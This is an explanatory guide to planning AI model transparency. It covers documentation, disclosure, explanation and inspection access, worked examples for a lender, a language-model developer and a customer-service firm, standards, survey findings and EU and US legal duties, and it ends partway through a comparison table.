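# Planning for transparency when developing an AI model

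## What transparency about an AI model consists of

Transparency about an artificial intelligence (AI) model means giving people who need it access to usable information about the model, how its developer made it and how it behaves. Those people may be regulators, researchers, companies that build products on the model, or someone whose loan application a bank has turned down. The international standard on the subject, ISO/IEC's *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025), has a similar definition, in which stakeholders "receive relevant information about the system". It sorts that information by whether it concerns the dataset, the model, the whole system or the social and environmental setting.

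Beyond that, people use the word loosely. *LLM-FACETS* (2026), a paper on evaluating language models, notes that people often mistake transparency for a single technical property such as explainability. Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, divide it chronologically into what happens before training, the model itself, and its later interactions with users and society. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) interprets the Act's transparency article as covering explainable outputs, traceable data and notices telling people that they are dealing with an AI.

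Developers planning their work will find it more useful to divide transparency by the tasks it involves: keeping records (documentation), giving information to outsiders (disclosure), accounting for a particular output (explanation), and letting an outsider examine the model (inspection access). Each task has its own deadline, and some fall before training starts.

### How a developer makes a model

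An AI model is a program that turns an input into an output, such as a row of customer data into a risk score or a question into a paragraph of text. Programmers collect examples and run a training procedure rather than writing the model's rules by hand. The procedure compares the model's outputs with the wanted ones and adjusts the numbers inside the model to reduce the errors. After many rounds, those numbers, called weights, hold what the model has learned. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, describes each weight in a neural network, the type of model behind most current AI, as the strength of a connection between two small processing units. Anyone who has the weights and the code can run the model, but the weights are hard to interpret because the file is a very long list of unlabeled numbers.

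Large language models, which produce text, are trained in stages. Pre-training exposes the model to billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further, usually on a smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples, and the firm that does it may have had no part in the pre-training. The same experts count six stages in all: collecting and cleaning data, pre-training, fine-tuning and related adjustments, combining the model with other software into a usable system, release, and monitoring and updates.

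A developer (a "provider" in EU law) builds or substantially modifies a model. A deployer, which can be the same company, uses the model in a product or a decision.

### Three developers

Suppose a lender wants to score loan applications. It has a table with one row per past customer, giving income, years in the current job, missed payments and whether the customer repaid. It trains a small model on this table, and its own loan officers use the scores, so the lender is both developer and deployer.

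A second company trains a general-purpose language model, one that can do many different tasks and that other firms build into their products. The company trains it on a large part of the public web and on licensed collections, and will never meet most of the people who read the model's output.

The third developer, a customer-service firm, takes another company's open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) and fine-tunes it on old support conversations. It then deploys the model in the chat windows of online shops.

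Intercom, a maker of customer-service software, is a real firm in this position. In March 2026 it announced Fin Apex 1.0, a model it had trained further on years of its own support data. A spokesperson told VentureBeat, a technology news site, that the company had started from an open-weight model but would not name it, "for competitive reasons" and because it planned to switch base models over time. Fin's website now advertises a successor, Apex 2.0, and Intercom states on its help pages that its customer-service models start from open-weight ones. Customers therefore know there is a base model but not which one, so they cannot look up what its developer has published about it.

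### Four kinds of transparency, each possible without the others

Documentation is the set of records, public or internal, that a developer keeps about data, training, tests and decisions. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) points out that lawmakers expect developers to meet most requirements of the AI Act through internal and confidential documents. One exception is the public summary of the data used to train a general-purpose AI (GPAI) model.

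Disclosure means giving information to someone outside the developer: the public, a customer, a user or a regulator. Who receives it matters a good deal. According to Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly lead to disclosures being made privately, which leaves the public no better informed than before.

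A developer can also publish a document that discloses very little. Blankvoort and colleagues graded five early summaries of training data and gave the lowest marks to Microsoft's document for its Phi-4 model, which scored 33% for transparency and 25% for usefulness. Microsoft answered a question about the use of public data by saying that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". An outsider cannot tell from this answer whether the company lacks the records or is withholding them. The grade may be a little harsh, because Microsoft had not labelled the document as the summary that the Act requires. By early December 2026, the AI Accountability Lab, the Dublin research group behind the grading, had found 80 published summaries. It also listed 46 models that, in its preliminary view, needed a summary but for which it could find none.

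Explanation means telling a particular person why a model gave a particular output. The lender can tell an applicant that the application was rejected because of two missed payments without publishing anything about its model. Even if it publishes a great deal, it may not explain any decision. A model card (a published description of a model's uses, tests and limits) and a datasheet (the equivalent for a dataset) cover all applicants at once, and *Record Sufficiency* (2026) observes that neither records any individual decision.

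Even a full account of the model may not answer the applicant's question. *Transparency as Answerability* (2026) argues that the question "Why was the candidate rejected?" is about a whole process, including acceptance criteria, competing candidates and decisions, and not just an algorithm. The lender's process includes a cut-off score and perhaps a loan officer's power to override it, neither of which is in the model's weights.

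Inspection access means that an outsider has permission and the technical means to test or examine the model, its data or its records. It does not require publication. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a paper on safety models in drug discovery, lists several ways for an authorised party to check the evidence without exposing trade secrets, including confidential review, independent audit and secure data environments.

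Access to one part of a model's history does not give researchers access to the rest. They can download an open-weight model and test it for as long as they like without learning what its developer trained it on. To learn that, they need a fully open model, which comes with its training data and code, or at least a developer who describes the data. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that models with disclosed training data accounted for over 79% of open-model downloads in 2022 but only 39% in 2025.

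### The process and the single output

People who ask how a model works may want to know how the developer built it or why it produced one result. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), separates the two in its guidance *What goes into an explanation?* A process-based explanation covers good practice across design and use. An outcome-based explanation gives the reasons for one decision in everyday language. For data, for example, the lender's process-based explanation would cover where the table of past customers came from, who chose it and how the lender checked its quality. Its outcome-based explanation would cover which facts about this applicant went into this score and where the lender got them.

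The second explanation does not follow from the first. A lender may have excellent records of how it built the model, but if it didn't store the data it fed in for an applicant, it cannot tell them whether an out-of-date income figure caused the rejection. Where a loan officer made the final decision after seeing the score, the ICO expects the lender to explain that judgement too.

How well a developer can explain a single output depends heavily on the type of model. An interpretable model is simple enough in form that a person can follow how it turns inputs into an output. The plainest example, which Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, set out in their survey of the field, is the linear model:

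y = a₀ + k₁x₁ + k₂x₂ + … + kₙxₙ

Here y is the output, a₀ a baseline, each x a fact about the case, and each k the weight learned for that fact in training. Suppose the lender's model starts everyone at 40 points, adds 2 for each year in the current job, and subtracts 15 for each missed payment, and the lender approves scores of 35 or more. An applicant with five years in the job and two missed payments gets 40 + 10 − 30 = 20. The sum itself is the explanation. The missed payments lowered the score by 30 points, and with one instead of two the score would have been 35, enough for the loan.

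Mumuni and Mumuni warn that when two inputs to a linear model rise and fall together, as age and years in a job tend to, their weights no longer show how much each contributes. The lender's sum would still be correct, but the lender might misjudge which inputs mattered.

A model is a black box if its workings are too complex to follow directly or if its owner keeps them secret. Large neural networks are black boxes in the first sense. To explain their outputs, developers mostly use post-hoc explanation, in which a separate method produces an explanation afterward, for example by changing one input at a time and observing how the output changes. Such an explanation can sound plausible but lack faithfulness, meaning that it doesn't describe what actually produced the output. The lender's scorecard avoids this problem because the sum it shows is the model's actual calculation.

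Developers can take a middle course by training a complex model from the start to produce the factors behind its answer along with the answer. Mumuni and Mumuni expect this to improve faithfulness, though some of the techniques may reduce accuracy. *Transparent AI*, a white paper from the Vector Institute in Toronto (Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues, 2025), advises technical teams to prefer inherently interpretable models wherever performance allows. How often it does is disputed.

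### What cannot wait until after training

Transparency needs a plan because some facts about a model are lost unless somebody records them at the time, and some properties cannot be added after training.

*IndustryLLM* (2026), a paper on training a language model for industrial purchasing, has an appendix of sample cases that show how prompts were used to rewrite, correct and score training text. The paper acknowledges that it has not established the links between those cases and the examples kept in the training set, or the original prompt templates and run records. For one question-and-answer case, the records needed include the saved copy of the model that attempted the question, its eight attempts, their raw scores and the decision threshold. Most of these are easy to save during the run.

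Data lineage is the record of where each part of the training data came from and what the developer did to it. A developer who does not keep this record can only partly reconstruct it later. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports that widely used text collections have missing or ambiguous licence and source information. The paper adds that an AI model may help to infer some of this information, but the result is partial, and the model may invent a source or confirm one that the investigator already suspected.

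The European Commission's *General FAQ* on training-data summaries allows for such losses. Developers who put a model on the EU market before 2 August 2025 may leave gaps in the summary if, despite their best efforts, the information is unavailable or too burdensome to retrieve, but they must state and justify the gaps.

The reasons data are missing are probably the easiest thing to lose, because the finished dataset holds no trace of them. *Beyond survivorship bias* recommends that drug developers record why some observations were never made or why their results were unavailable. Similarly, the lending table contains no repayment history for people the lender turned away, and five years on nobody can tell from the table whether a group is missing because of a lending policy, a software fault or the habits of one branch. One remedy is to record who decided what, and when. The checklist in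 *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance* (2026) calls for a person and a date beside each rule for including or excluding data and each cleaning step. Developers who write everything up at the end also face what *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) calls code–document drift, in which the data, code and settings keep changing and the document soon no longer matches the system.

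The most obvious property is the form of the model. A lender that has trained a neural network cannot turn it into the scorecard above and would have to start again with a different model. Ramachandram and colleagues therefore want interpretability to be a design principle "rather than a retrospective add-on". Their advice comes from work with companies rather than an experiment, but this point hardly needs experimental evidence. The language-model company cannot choose a scorecard, since no simple formula can write essays. It can still decide beforehand which records and intermediate copies of the model to keep, and how training will treat the model's written reasoning, which is the text it produces before an answer.

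Other forms of transparency can be added later. A developer can publish a document late, give an auditor access years after release, or apply a new post-hoc method to an old model, provided the necessary material still exists and no contract or privacy duty prevents it.

| Kind | What it needs | Latest stage at which a developer can secure it |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Someone who records sources, settings, tests and reasons, with names and dates | During each step: data records at collection, training records during the run |
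| Disclosure | Records with substance, and the right to share them | Release or later for publishing; data collection for the records and sharing rights behind it |
| Explanation | An interpretable model, or a post-hoc method; in both cases the stored inputs and model version | Before training for an interpretable model; after training for a post-hoc method; the moment of each decision for stored inputs |
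| Inspection access | Surviving copies of model, data and records; permission; a secure way in | After release for permission; during training for the copies |

Several of these points have already passed by the time the customer-service firm gets involved. It cannot obtain information that the base model's developer failed to record or will not share, so its only real influence is its choice of base model. The European Commission accepts this division of labour. A firm that modifies a general-purpose model so much that it becomes the provider of a new one describes only the training content it added, and refers readers to the original model's summary for the rest. If the original developer never published a summary, the firm has nothing to refer them to.

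## Deciding who needs to know what

The customer-service firm could have avoided that gap by first working out what the shops and their customers would want to know, then choosing a base model whose developer had published that information. A developer starting from scratch has more freedom, since it can collect data, choose a type of model and keep records with particular questions in mind. *IEEE P7001* (2021), an account of a draft standard for autonomous systems by some of its drafters, calls the document that results from this planning a system transparency specification. Designers write it before or during the design work.

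### Writing a requirement

A promise to "be transparent with customers" is too vague for an engineer to implement or a tester to check. A usable requirement has six parts, filled in here for the people the lender turns down.

| Part | What the developer writes down | The lender's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | A role, and what people in it already know | Applicants refused a loan, with no training in statistics |
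| Question | One question, in the audience's own words | "What would have had to be different?" |
| Action | What the answer lets them do | Dispute a wrong record |
| Detail | How much to tell them, and in what form | One changed fact, in one sentence of the refusal letter |
| Evidence | The records or tools that can supply a true answer | Stored inputs, cut-off and model version for each application |
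| Test | A check that can fail, who runs it and what counts as a pass | Someone outside the team draws 50 refusals, changes the stated fact and reruns the model; all 50 scores must reach the cut-off |

The applicant in the earlier example, who scored 20 against a cut-off of 35, would read that they would have reached the cut-off with one missed payment instead of two. If the second missed payment was a clerical error, the applicant would know what to dispute.

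The action a person wants to take comes before the detail because it determines how much detail is useful. The ICO says people can use the reasons behind a decision to challenge it, or to change something and get a better result next time. Telling an applicant that they needed one fewer missed payment doesn't help if their record is correct and they want to reapply. They also need to know about a change they can still make, which in this case would be spending eight more years in the same job.

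The wording of a requirement can also unintentionally limit the choice of model. A tester can change one fact and rerun any kind of model, but if the lender had promised to state exactly how many points each fact added or removed, it would have ruled out most neural networks. The lender may want to rule them out, but it should do so knowingly.

Tests also need to be tried out. In *MÖVE*, a benchmark of language models for German public administration, Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) scored what developers disclose on 20 topics, giving 0 for no information, 1 for partial information and 2 for clear, verifiable information. Two people scored independently, using only developers' websites, model cards and technical papers. Even so, an automated scorer run as a cross-check gave different scores in 27.4% of cases, which a team member then had to review. The team also loosened the criteria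 on two topics, because a strict reading would have marked down whole classes of model however well documented they were. A developer can find such problems early by having two people apply a draft test to an existing product and comparing their results.

### Finding the questions

*Transparency as Answerability*, by three researchers at Umeå University, works out what people need to ask about an AI system from the rights and duties they already have. Before anyone bought an AI tool, a recruiter had to treat candidates equally and an appeals assessor had to reconstruct disputed decisions. The lender can likewise start by asking what its complaints handlers must already be able to find out.

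The paper's main argument is that transparency is a relation between a whole decision process and a role, so nobody can read it off the model alone. It describes a role R by three things:

R = ⟨Q_R, S_R, V_R⟩

A process is transparent to people in a given role if they have the information to settle every question they need answered about it. What they know about how the process is built must settle their questions about its structure, and what they can see of actual cases, for instance in logs, must settle their questions about cases. Information fully settles a question when it rules out all the possible answers but one.

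The researchers applied this to a recruitment tool that a municipality was considering. The tool interviews candidates by chat and scores their answers. Its design is enough to establish that the CV does not affect the score, because no route leads from one to the other. But the design contains three automatic routes and one in which a human evaluator takes over, so only a record of the case could establish whether a machine scored a particular candidate. The results that recruiters received did not show which route had produced a score.

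The researchers then compared three ways of fitting the same tool into the municipality's hiring process:

- The tool takes in applications and removes candidates who lack a mandatory qualification. Recruiters assess everyone else themselves, and can still say whether a given candidate meets the criteria.
- The tool's ranking replaces the scores that recruiters and managers used to give before their selection meeting. Recruiters can now answer that question only in part.
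- Only the top-ranked candidates go on to tests and interviews. For the others, recruiters cannot answer it at all, because no human assessor has looked at them.

The tool made at least one question easier to answer. The municipality's selection meetings were informal and left few notes, so without AI the personnel manager could not reconstruct from records how a decision was made. The researchers rated that question as partly answerable when the tool's ranking was used. After the assessment, the municipality started logging informal decisions, and the vendor had to disclose which candidates a human had scored.

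The paper also discusses partial disclosure. If an applicant knows six facts that went into a decision, but not that another step could overrule them, those facts do not explain the result. In the lender's process, a loan officer can override the model, so a refusal letter that lists only the model's inputs may mislead even if every line is correct.

This is a single case, and the researchers rated the answers themselves. One of them co-owns the auditing firm that was paid for the assessment. But the comparison of the three arrangements doesn't depend much on their ratings, because no human can vouch for the rejection of a candidate whom no human saw. The bigger limitation is that the method starts from a list of legitimate questions and gives no way to decide what belongs on it. It also doesn't address whether people understand the answers they get.

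Some questions, like the one about the CV, do have answers at the level of the model or tool. The developer of a general-purpose model has to work mostly at that level because it cannot map the processes of thousands of deployers. It can still ask what those deployers will need from it to answer their own customers.

### What four frameworks contribute

The best source of questions is probably ICO and The Alan Turing Institute's *Explaining decisions made with AI*, guidance from 2020 by the UK regulator and the country's national institute for data science. It distinguishes six kinds of explanation:

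- rationale: the reasons for the decision
- responsibility: who developed and runs the system, and whom to ask for a human review
- data: what information went into the decision and where it came from
- fairness: what the organisation did to avoid bias, and whether this person received equitable treatment
- safety and performance: what it did to make the system accurate, reliable and secure
- impact: how it considered the effects on the person and on society

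The guidance also tells organisations to consider who will receive an explanation, such as staff who must pass it on, the people affected (with particular thought for children and vulnerable groups), or auditors. An organisation should ask whether its explanation tools are "good enough to provide meaningful and accurate information", but the guidance sets no threshold, so each organisation has to decide for itself. Because the guidance covers decisions about individuals, it will be less useful to a language-model company than to a lender. ICO and The Alan Turing Institute's *Part 2*, on putting the guidance into practice, describes it as good practice and not a statutory code. The ICO put the guidance under review after Parliament changed data protection law in June 2025.

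IEEE 7001-2021, the finished version of the draft standard mentioned above, is stronger on tests. Its purpose is to set out "measurable, testable levels of transparency" (IEEE, 2021). *IEEE P7001* explains that the draft has five audiences: users, the public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Each audience has its own scale from 0 (no transparency) to 5. On the scale for accident investigators, a robot needs a recording device to reach level 1, a data log that follows an existing standard to reach level 3, and a log that includes the reasons for high-level decisions to reach level 4. An assessor checks only whether the required property is demonstrably present.

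The standard leaves the choice of level to a separate assessment of ethical risks. In their worked example, a fictional maker of hospital vacuum cleaners, the drafters recommend also recording why a higher level is unnecessary. A product can comply by reaching level 1 for a single audience, so a buyer learns very little from "complies with IEEE 7001" without the five scores. Level 3 for users requires answers to "why" questions, which the drafters in 2021 considered beyond the state of the art in robotics. Any chatbot will now produce such answers, whether or not they are faithful, so checking that they are present is not enough. The draft's definition of transparency does require the information to be honest, but a tester would have to check that separately.

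ISO/IEC 12792, published in November 2025, works best as a checklist for the detail and evidence parts of a requirement. It lists items that a developer might otherwise forget. For a system, these include uses to rule out and logging arrangements. For a model, they include its dependence on other models, and for a dataset, its provenance, preparation and maintenance. The standard provides a shared vocabulary and explains how each item serves different people's objectives. It is meant as a basis for more specific standards, and developers must set their own thresholds.

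The AI Risk Management Framework (2023) from NIST, the US standards institute, is the most general of the four. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *The SMART+ Framework for AI Systems*, summarise its four functions as Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. For transparency, that would mean putting someone in charge of the requirements, working out who will use the model and whom it may harm, running the tests, and acting on the results before and after release. The framework also covers safety, fairness and other qualities, and it sets no level of transparency that a model has to reach. Kandikatla and Radeljić advise making controls stricter as the risk rises.

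A developer can combine these sources without much conflict, taking questions from the ICO, the form of the tests from IEEE, the checklist from ISO/IEC and the division of responsibility from NIST. It will still have to check whether its audiences can find and use the information it provides.

### What users, builders and policymakers report

Smith and colleagues asked 400 people about this between October 2025 and April 2026: 250 end-users of generative AI, 94 builders (who develop models or build products on them) and 56 people who make or advise on AI policy. Respondents rated the importance of 13 features from 1 to 5. Six are features people may see while using a tool, such as source citations, confidence indicators and statements of what the tool should not be used for. The other seven concern governance, such as training-data information, independent audits and ways to seek redress.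 Respondents also reported whether a tool they had used recently or regularly offered each feature. The researchers rescaled the importance ratings to 0–100 and subtracted the percentage who said the feature was available.

All three groups considered almost everything important. They differed in what they thought they could get.

| | End-users | Builders | Policymakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average importance (0–100) | 81.9 | 83.7 | 83.2 |
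| Average availability (%) | 46.9 | 65.1 | 60.2 |
| Gap in the paper's text | 35 | 17 | 22 |
| Gap in the note to a figure | 35.6 | 19.4 | 23.0 |
| Current practice reflects their needs "very well" | 28% | 53% | 49% |

The paper does not explain why it gives two sets of gaps, but the order is the same in both. The exact values are unreliable because they subtract a share of yes answers from an opinion score. They also leave out everyone who answered "I don't know", which was 121 people for independent audits and 112 for training data, compared with 10 to 35 for the features that people use directly.

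Availability here means what people believed was available. Among builders, 80% believed privacy information existed, compared with only 66% of end-users. The researchers suspect that builders know where to look. The groups may also have had different tools in mind. The gap was wider for model cards, which 76% of builders but 32% of end-users knew about. A developer could therefore publish an excellent model card, pass a test that checks whether the card exists, and still reach few of its intended readers. A better test checks whether someone from that audience, starting at the ordinary chat window, finds the answer.

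The largest gap for end-users, 55 points, concerned confidence indicators (the gap was 29 points for builders and 30 for policymakers). It would be easy to close this gap badly, because any model can print the survey's sample wording, "I am 96% confident that this answer is correct", whether or not the number is accurate. A proper requirement would set a standard for accuracy, for example that between 870 and 930 of every 1,000 test answers labelled 90% confident are correct.

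Priorities also shifted with the situation. Respondents first imagined asking a chatbot where the magnetic north pole is, and picked the three features that would help them most. End-users then imagined asking about a headache that had lasted four hours, and the share who picked usage limits rose from 12% to 44%. Builders instead imagined choosing a model for a product, and the share rose from 15% to 38%. The researchers attribute the change to the stakes and the type of task.

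The wording of the options may partly explain the difference. In the headache scenario, the limit was worded as useful advice to consult a medical professional. In the north pole scenario, it restricted the chatbot to "educational study support", which would help hardly anyone. Under either reading, people value a statement of limits when it bears on what they are about to do.

The researchers used a convenience sample, recruiting 290 people through Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies, and 110 through their own professional networks. Two-thirds of respondents lived in the United States or South Africa, nearly two-thirds were under 35, and all spoke English, so the percentages may not match those for a developer's own users. But the difference between end-users and builders is large enough that a more representative sample would probably show a difference in the same direction.

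### Requirements for the lender and the language-model company

The lender already has a requirement for rejected applicants. It might add these three:

| Audience and action | Vague version | Testable requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan officer deciding whether to override a score | "Staff will understand the model." | The officer's screen shows every fact the model used, with its source and date | Each officer reviews ten past cases, three of them with a planted data error, and finds at least two of the errors |
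| Complaints handler reconstructing a decision | "The process will be auditable." | For three years the lender stores the inputs, model version, score, cut-off, final decision and reason for any override | Each quarter an outsider to the team picks 30 decisions, finds every record within a day and gets the same scores on rerunning the model |
| Risk committee deciding whether to score a new group of customers | "We will use representative data." | Before training, the data team records which kinds of applicant the table lacks, and why | A reviewer with only this record judges whether the table covers each of ten sample applicants, and gets at least nine right |

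The language-model company will rarely meet its readers, so its requirements lean more on published documents and on tests with outsiders.

| Audience and action | Vague version | Testable requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm deciding whether the model suits its product | "We will publish the model's limitations." | The release document lists uses the company tested and supports, uses it advises against and uses it did not test | Two outsiders sort 20 proposed uses into these groups from the document alone, with at least 18 correct each |
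| Person with a symptom deciding whether to see a doctor | "Users will be aware of the risks." | The answer itself states that the model cannot diagnose, and when to seek care | The statement appears in at least 195 of 200 scripted health conversations, and 40 of 50 test readers can repeat its main point |
| Website owner asking whether the company trained on the site | "We will be open about our data." | From the first day of collection, the company records each document's web address, date and processing | Staff answer queries about 20 sites, ten of them in the training data, within five working days and without error |
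| Researcher tracing when a behaviour appeared | "We support independent research." | The company keeps a working copy of the model from the end of each training stage, with code and settings | Before release, an engineer who did not train the model loads each copy and reproduces its recorded test scores |

The numbers in these tables are illustrative, and a developer should set its own based on how much harm a failure would do. Small samples are weak evidence of a low error rate. A statistical rule of thumb is to divide three by the sample size, so even if all 50 refusal letters pass, the true share of wrong letters could still be about 6%. To be reasonably sure that the share is below 1%, the lender would have to check 300 letters and find no errors.

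To meet the website owner's and the researcher's requirements, the language-model company must pay for the data records and the stored copies during collection and training, before it has anything to sell. The customer-service firm can adopt the requirement for a supported-uses document as a condition when it chooses its next base model.

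## What the law requires, and of whom

Legislators have set requirements beyond those the lender and the language-model company set for themselves. Before training starts, a developer can identify most of the legal requirements that apply to it by asking how much computing power the model will take, whether anyone will use it in decisions about people, whether the public will deal with it directly, and where the company will offer it. Location affects which duties follow from the other answers, because these laws also apply to companies based elsewhere that do business in the territory. A Texas company that offers a model in the EU has the same duties there as a French one.

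These are the main laws in early December 2026:

| Law | Whom it covers | Starts | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Providers of models above roughly 10²³ training operations, with more duties above 10²⁵ | 2 August 2025; 2 August 2027 for models already on the market by then | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers and deployers of AI in listed uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 December 2027; 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products | The same |
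| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Providers and deployers of chatbots, content generators and some other systems | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for marking by older content generators | The same |
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation, for large developers only |
| California AB 2013 | Developers of generative AI offered to Californians | 1 January 2026 | None of its own |
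| California AI Transparency Act | As first passed, image, video and audio generators with over a million monthly users | 2 August 2026, before a later rewrite | As first passed, $5,000 per violation per day |
| New York RAISE Act | As SB 53 | 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation, for large developers only |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Developers and deployers of automated tools that influence important decisions | 1 January 2027 | $20,000 per violation under the state's general consumer law |

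### The size of the model

Legislators measure size by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. A developer of a language model can estimate it in advance:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model processes in training. For each token, each weight takes part in about two operations when the model produces its output and about four more when the training procedure calculates the corrections. If the language-model company plans to train a model with 200 billion weights on 20 trillion tokens, it will need about 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations.

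That is far above the lowest EU threshold. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or can generate images or video from text. Its provider must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to firms that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A provider that releases the model under a free and open-source licence is exempt from the first two duties, unless the model falls into the upper tier.

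The upper tier starts at 10²⁵ operations, where the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm. Providers must evaluate such a model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and attack. They must also notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that they will. Our company already estimates that its model will exceed the threshold, so the notification could be due before training has finished.

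Providers may follow a voluntary code to show that they comply. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the list. Providers that do not sign have the same legal duties but must show compliance in their own way.

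The laws in California and New York apply from a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, about four times what the company plans to use. If its next model had twice as many weights and twice as much training text, it would take 9.6 × 10²⁵ operations, just under the threshold. Both states also count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward), so a little over 4% more computing at those stages would put the model over the threshold.

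Under SB 53, as given in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training a model on which it intends to use that much computing power. It must publish a transparency report by the time it releases the model, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them. It becomes a "large" frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Large developers must also publish a frontier AI framework, which describes how they manage catastrophic risks, and regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of the risks from using their models internally. A smaller frontier developer that skips its transparency report breaks the law, but the statute's civil penalty doesn't apply to it.

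New York's RAISE Act now closely tracks California's law, after the governor signed an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended text (New York State Senate, *S. 8828*) gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with a new state office, renew it every two years and pay a share of the office's costs. Illinois has gone further by requiring yearly independent audits, according to a Taiwanese news report, 葉's *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (2026).

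All of these thresholds can change. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to revise the state's definitions, so a developer with a long project should repeat the calculation before each training run.

### When a fine-tuner becomes a provider

Under the Commission's guidelines, a firm that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Suppose the customer-service firm's base model has 32 billion weights and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens, which took about 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations. Training it further on three passes through a billion tokens of support conversations takes about 5.8 × 10²⁰ operations, one five-thousandth of the original. To reach a third, the firm would have to process 5 trillion tokens.

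Firms often don't know how much computing power went into a base model. In that case, the guidelines compare the computing power used to modify the model with a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ if the base model poses systemic risk. The customer-service firm's modification is well below both figures.

SB 53 would probably not apply to the firm either, even if its base model had taken more than 10²⁶ operations to train, because the definition refers to the computing power that the developer itself has used or intends to use. AB 2013 sets no minimum amount of computing. It requires anyone who makes or substantially modifies a generative AI system for the public to publish a statement about its training data. Substantial modification includes fine-tuning that materially changes how the system performs. The firm therefore probably has to publish this statement under California law,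 even though its change is too small to matter under the EU's rules for models. xAI has challenged AB 2013 in court.

### Use in decisions about people

Under EU law, assessing whether a person is creditworthy is a high-risk use of AI whatever the size of the model, along with uses in areas such as employment and education. The provider of a high-risk system needs technical documentation, automatic logs, instructions for use and a declaration of conformity. A lender that uses such a system must also write a fundamental rights impact assessment, for which the Commission is testing a draft template.

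These duties were due to start in August 2026. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, came into force on 27 July and moved them to 2 December 2027 without changing the substance of the list of high-risk uses, as the law firm Reed Smith explains. AI in products such as lifts and medical devices has until 2 August 2028. Despite the delay, a lender that collects data and trains a model in early 2027 needs to keep the records from the start, because it will probably still be using the model when the duties begin.

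The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers technology that processes personal data and produces an output, such as a score, that materially influences a consequential decision in areas such as lending, hiring, housing and health care. The output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, but the law can still apply when a human makes the final decision. A lender could not avoid the law by choosing a simple scorecard over a neural network.

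The statute distinguishes developers from deployers. Companies that sell such a tool must give its users documentation on matters such as intended uses, known limitations and categories of training data. The lender built its model for its own use and doesn't offer it to anyone else, so it counts only as a deployer. It must tell applicants that it uses the technology, send a further notice within 30 days of refusing someone and keep records for three years. A rejected applicant can ask for corrections and, where commercially reasonable, a human review. The lender's refusal letter under federal credit law can also serve as the Colorado notice if it contains what Colorado requires.

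Until 2030, the attorney general must generally give companies 60 days to fix a violation if a fix is possible, but not if they violated the law knowingly or repeatedly. The law gives applicants no new right to sue.

California's rules on automated decisions also take effect on 1 January 2027, but their scope is narrower. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that they apply only to businesses above certain size limits, and only when a system makes a significant decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it with other relevant information and have authority to change the decision. A lender whose officers do all this falls under Colorado's law but outside California's rules. If the officers just approve whatever the model recommends, the lender may fall under both. The lender's test with planted data errors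 would be useful evidence because it measures whether officers examine what is on the screen. California's privacy law also exempts data already covered by federal financial-privacy law, which may remove much of a lender's data from the rules.

The language-model company can plan ahead to stay largely outside Colorado's law. The statute exempts technology that communicates in natural language if nobody markets or configures it for consequential decisions and an acceptable-use policy forbids that use. If the sales team advertises the model for screening tenants, the exemption no longer applies.

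### Contact with the public

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required providers of chatbots to make sure people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must also mark the output in a form that software can detect. According to the law firm WSGR, systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add the marking, a grace period that has just ended. Deployers must disclose deepfakes and the use of emotion recognition.

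These duties depend on the product rather than the amount of training. The customer-service firm has them for its chat windows even though it isn't the provider of the underlying model. The lender has none of them as long as only its own staff see the scores.

California's AI Transparency Act will rarely affect a company whose models generate only text. As first passed, it required developers of large image, video and audio generators to mark the output and offer a free detection tool. A July 2026 listing by AI Law Tracker gives 2 August 2026 as the Act's starting date, but California has since rewritten the Act through SB 1000. Developers of such generators should work from the amended text.

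### The three cases

The table assumes that each company does business in the EU, California and Colorado, and that the language-model company offers its own chatbot as well as the model.

| Trigger | Lender | Language-model company | Customer-service firm |
|---|---|---|---|
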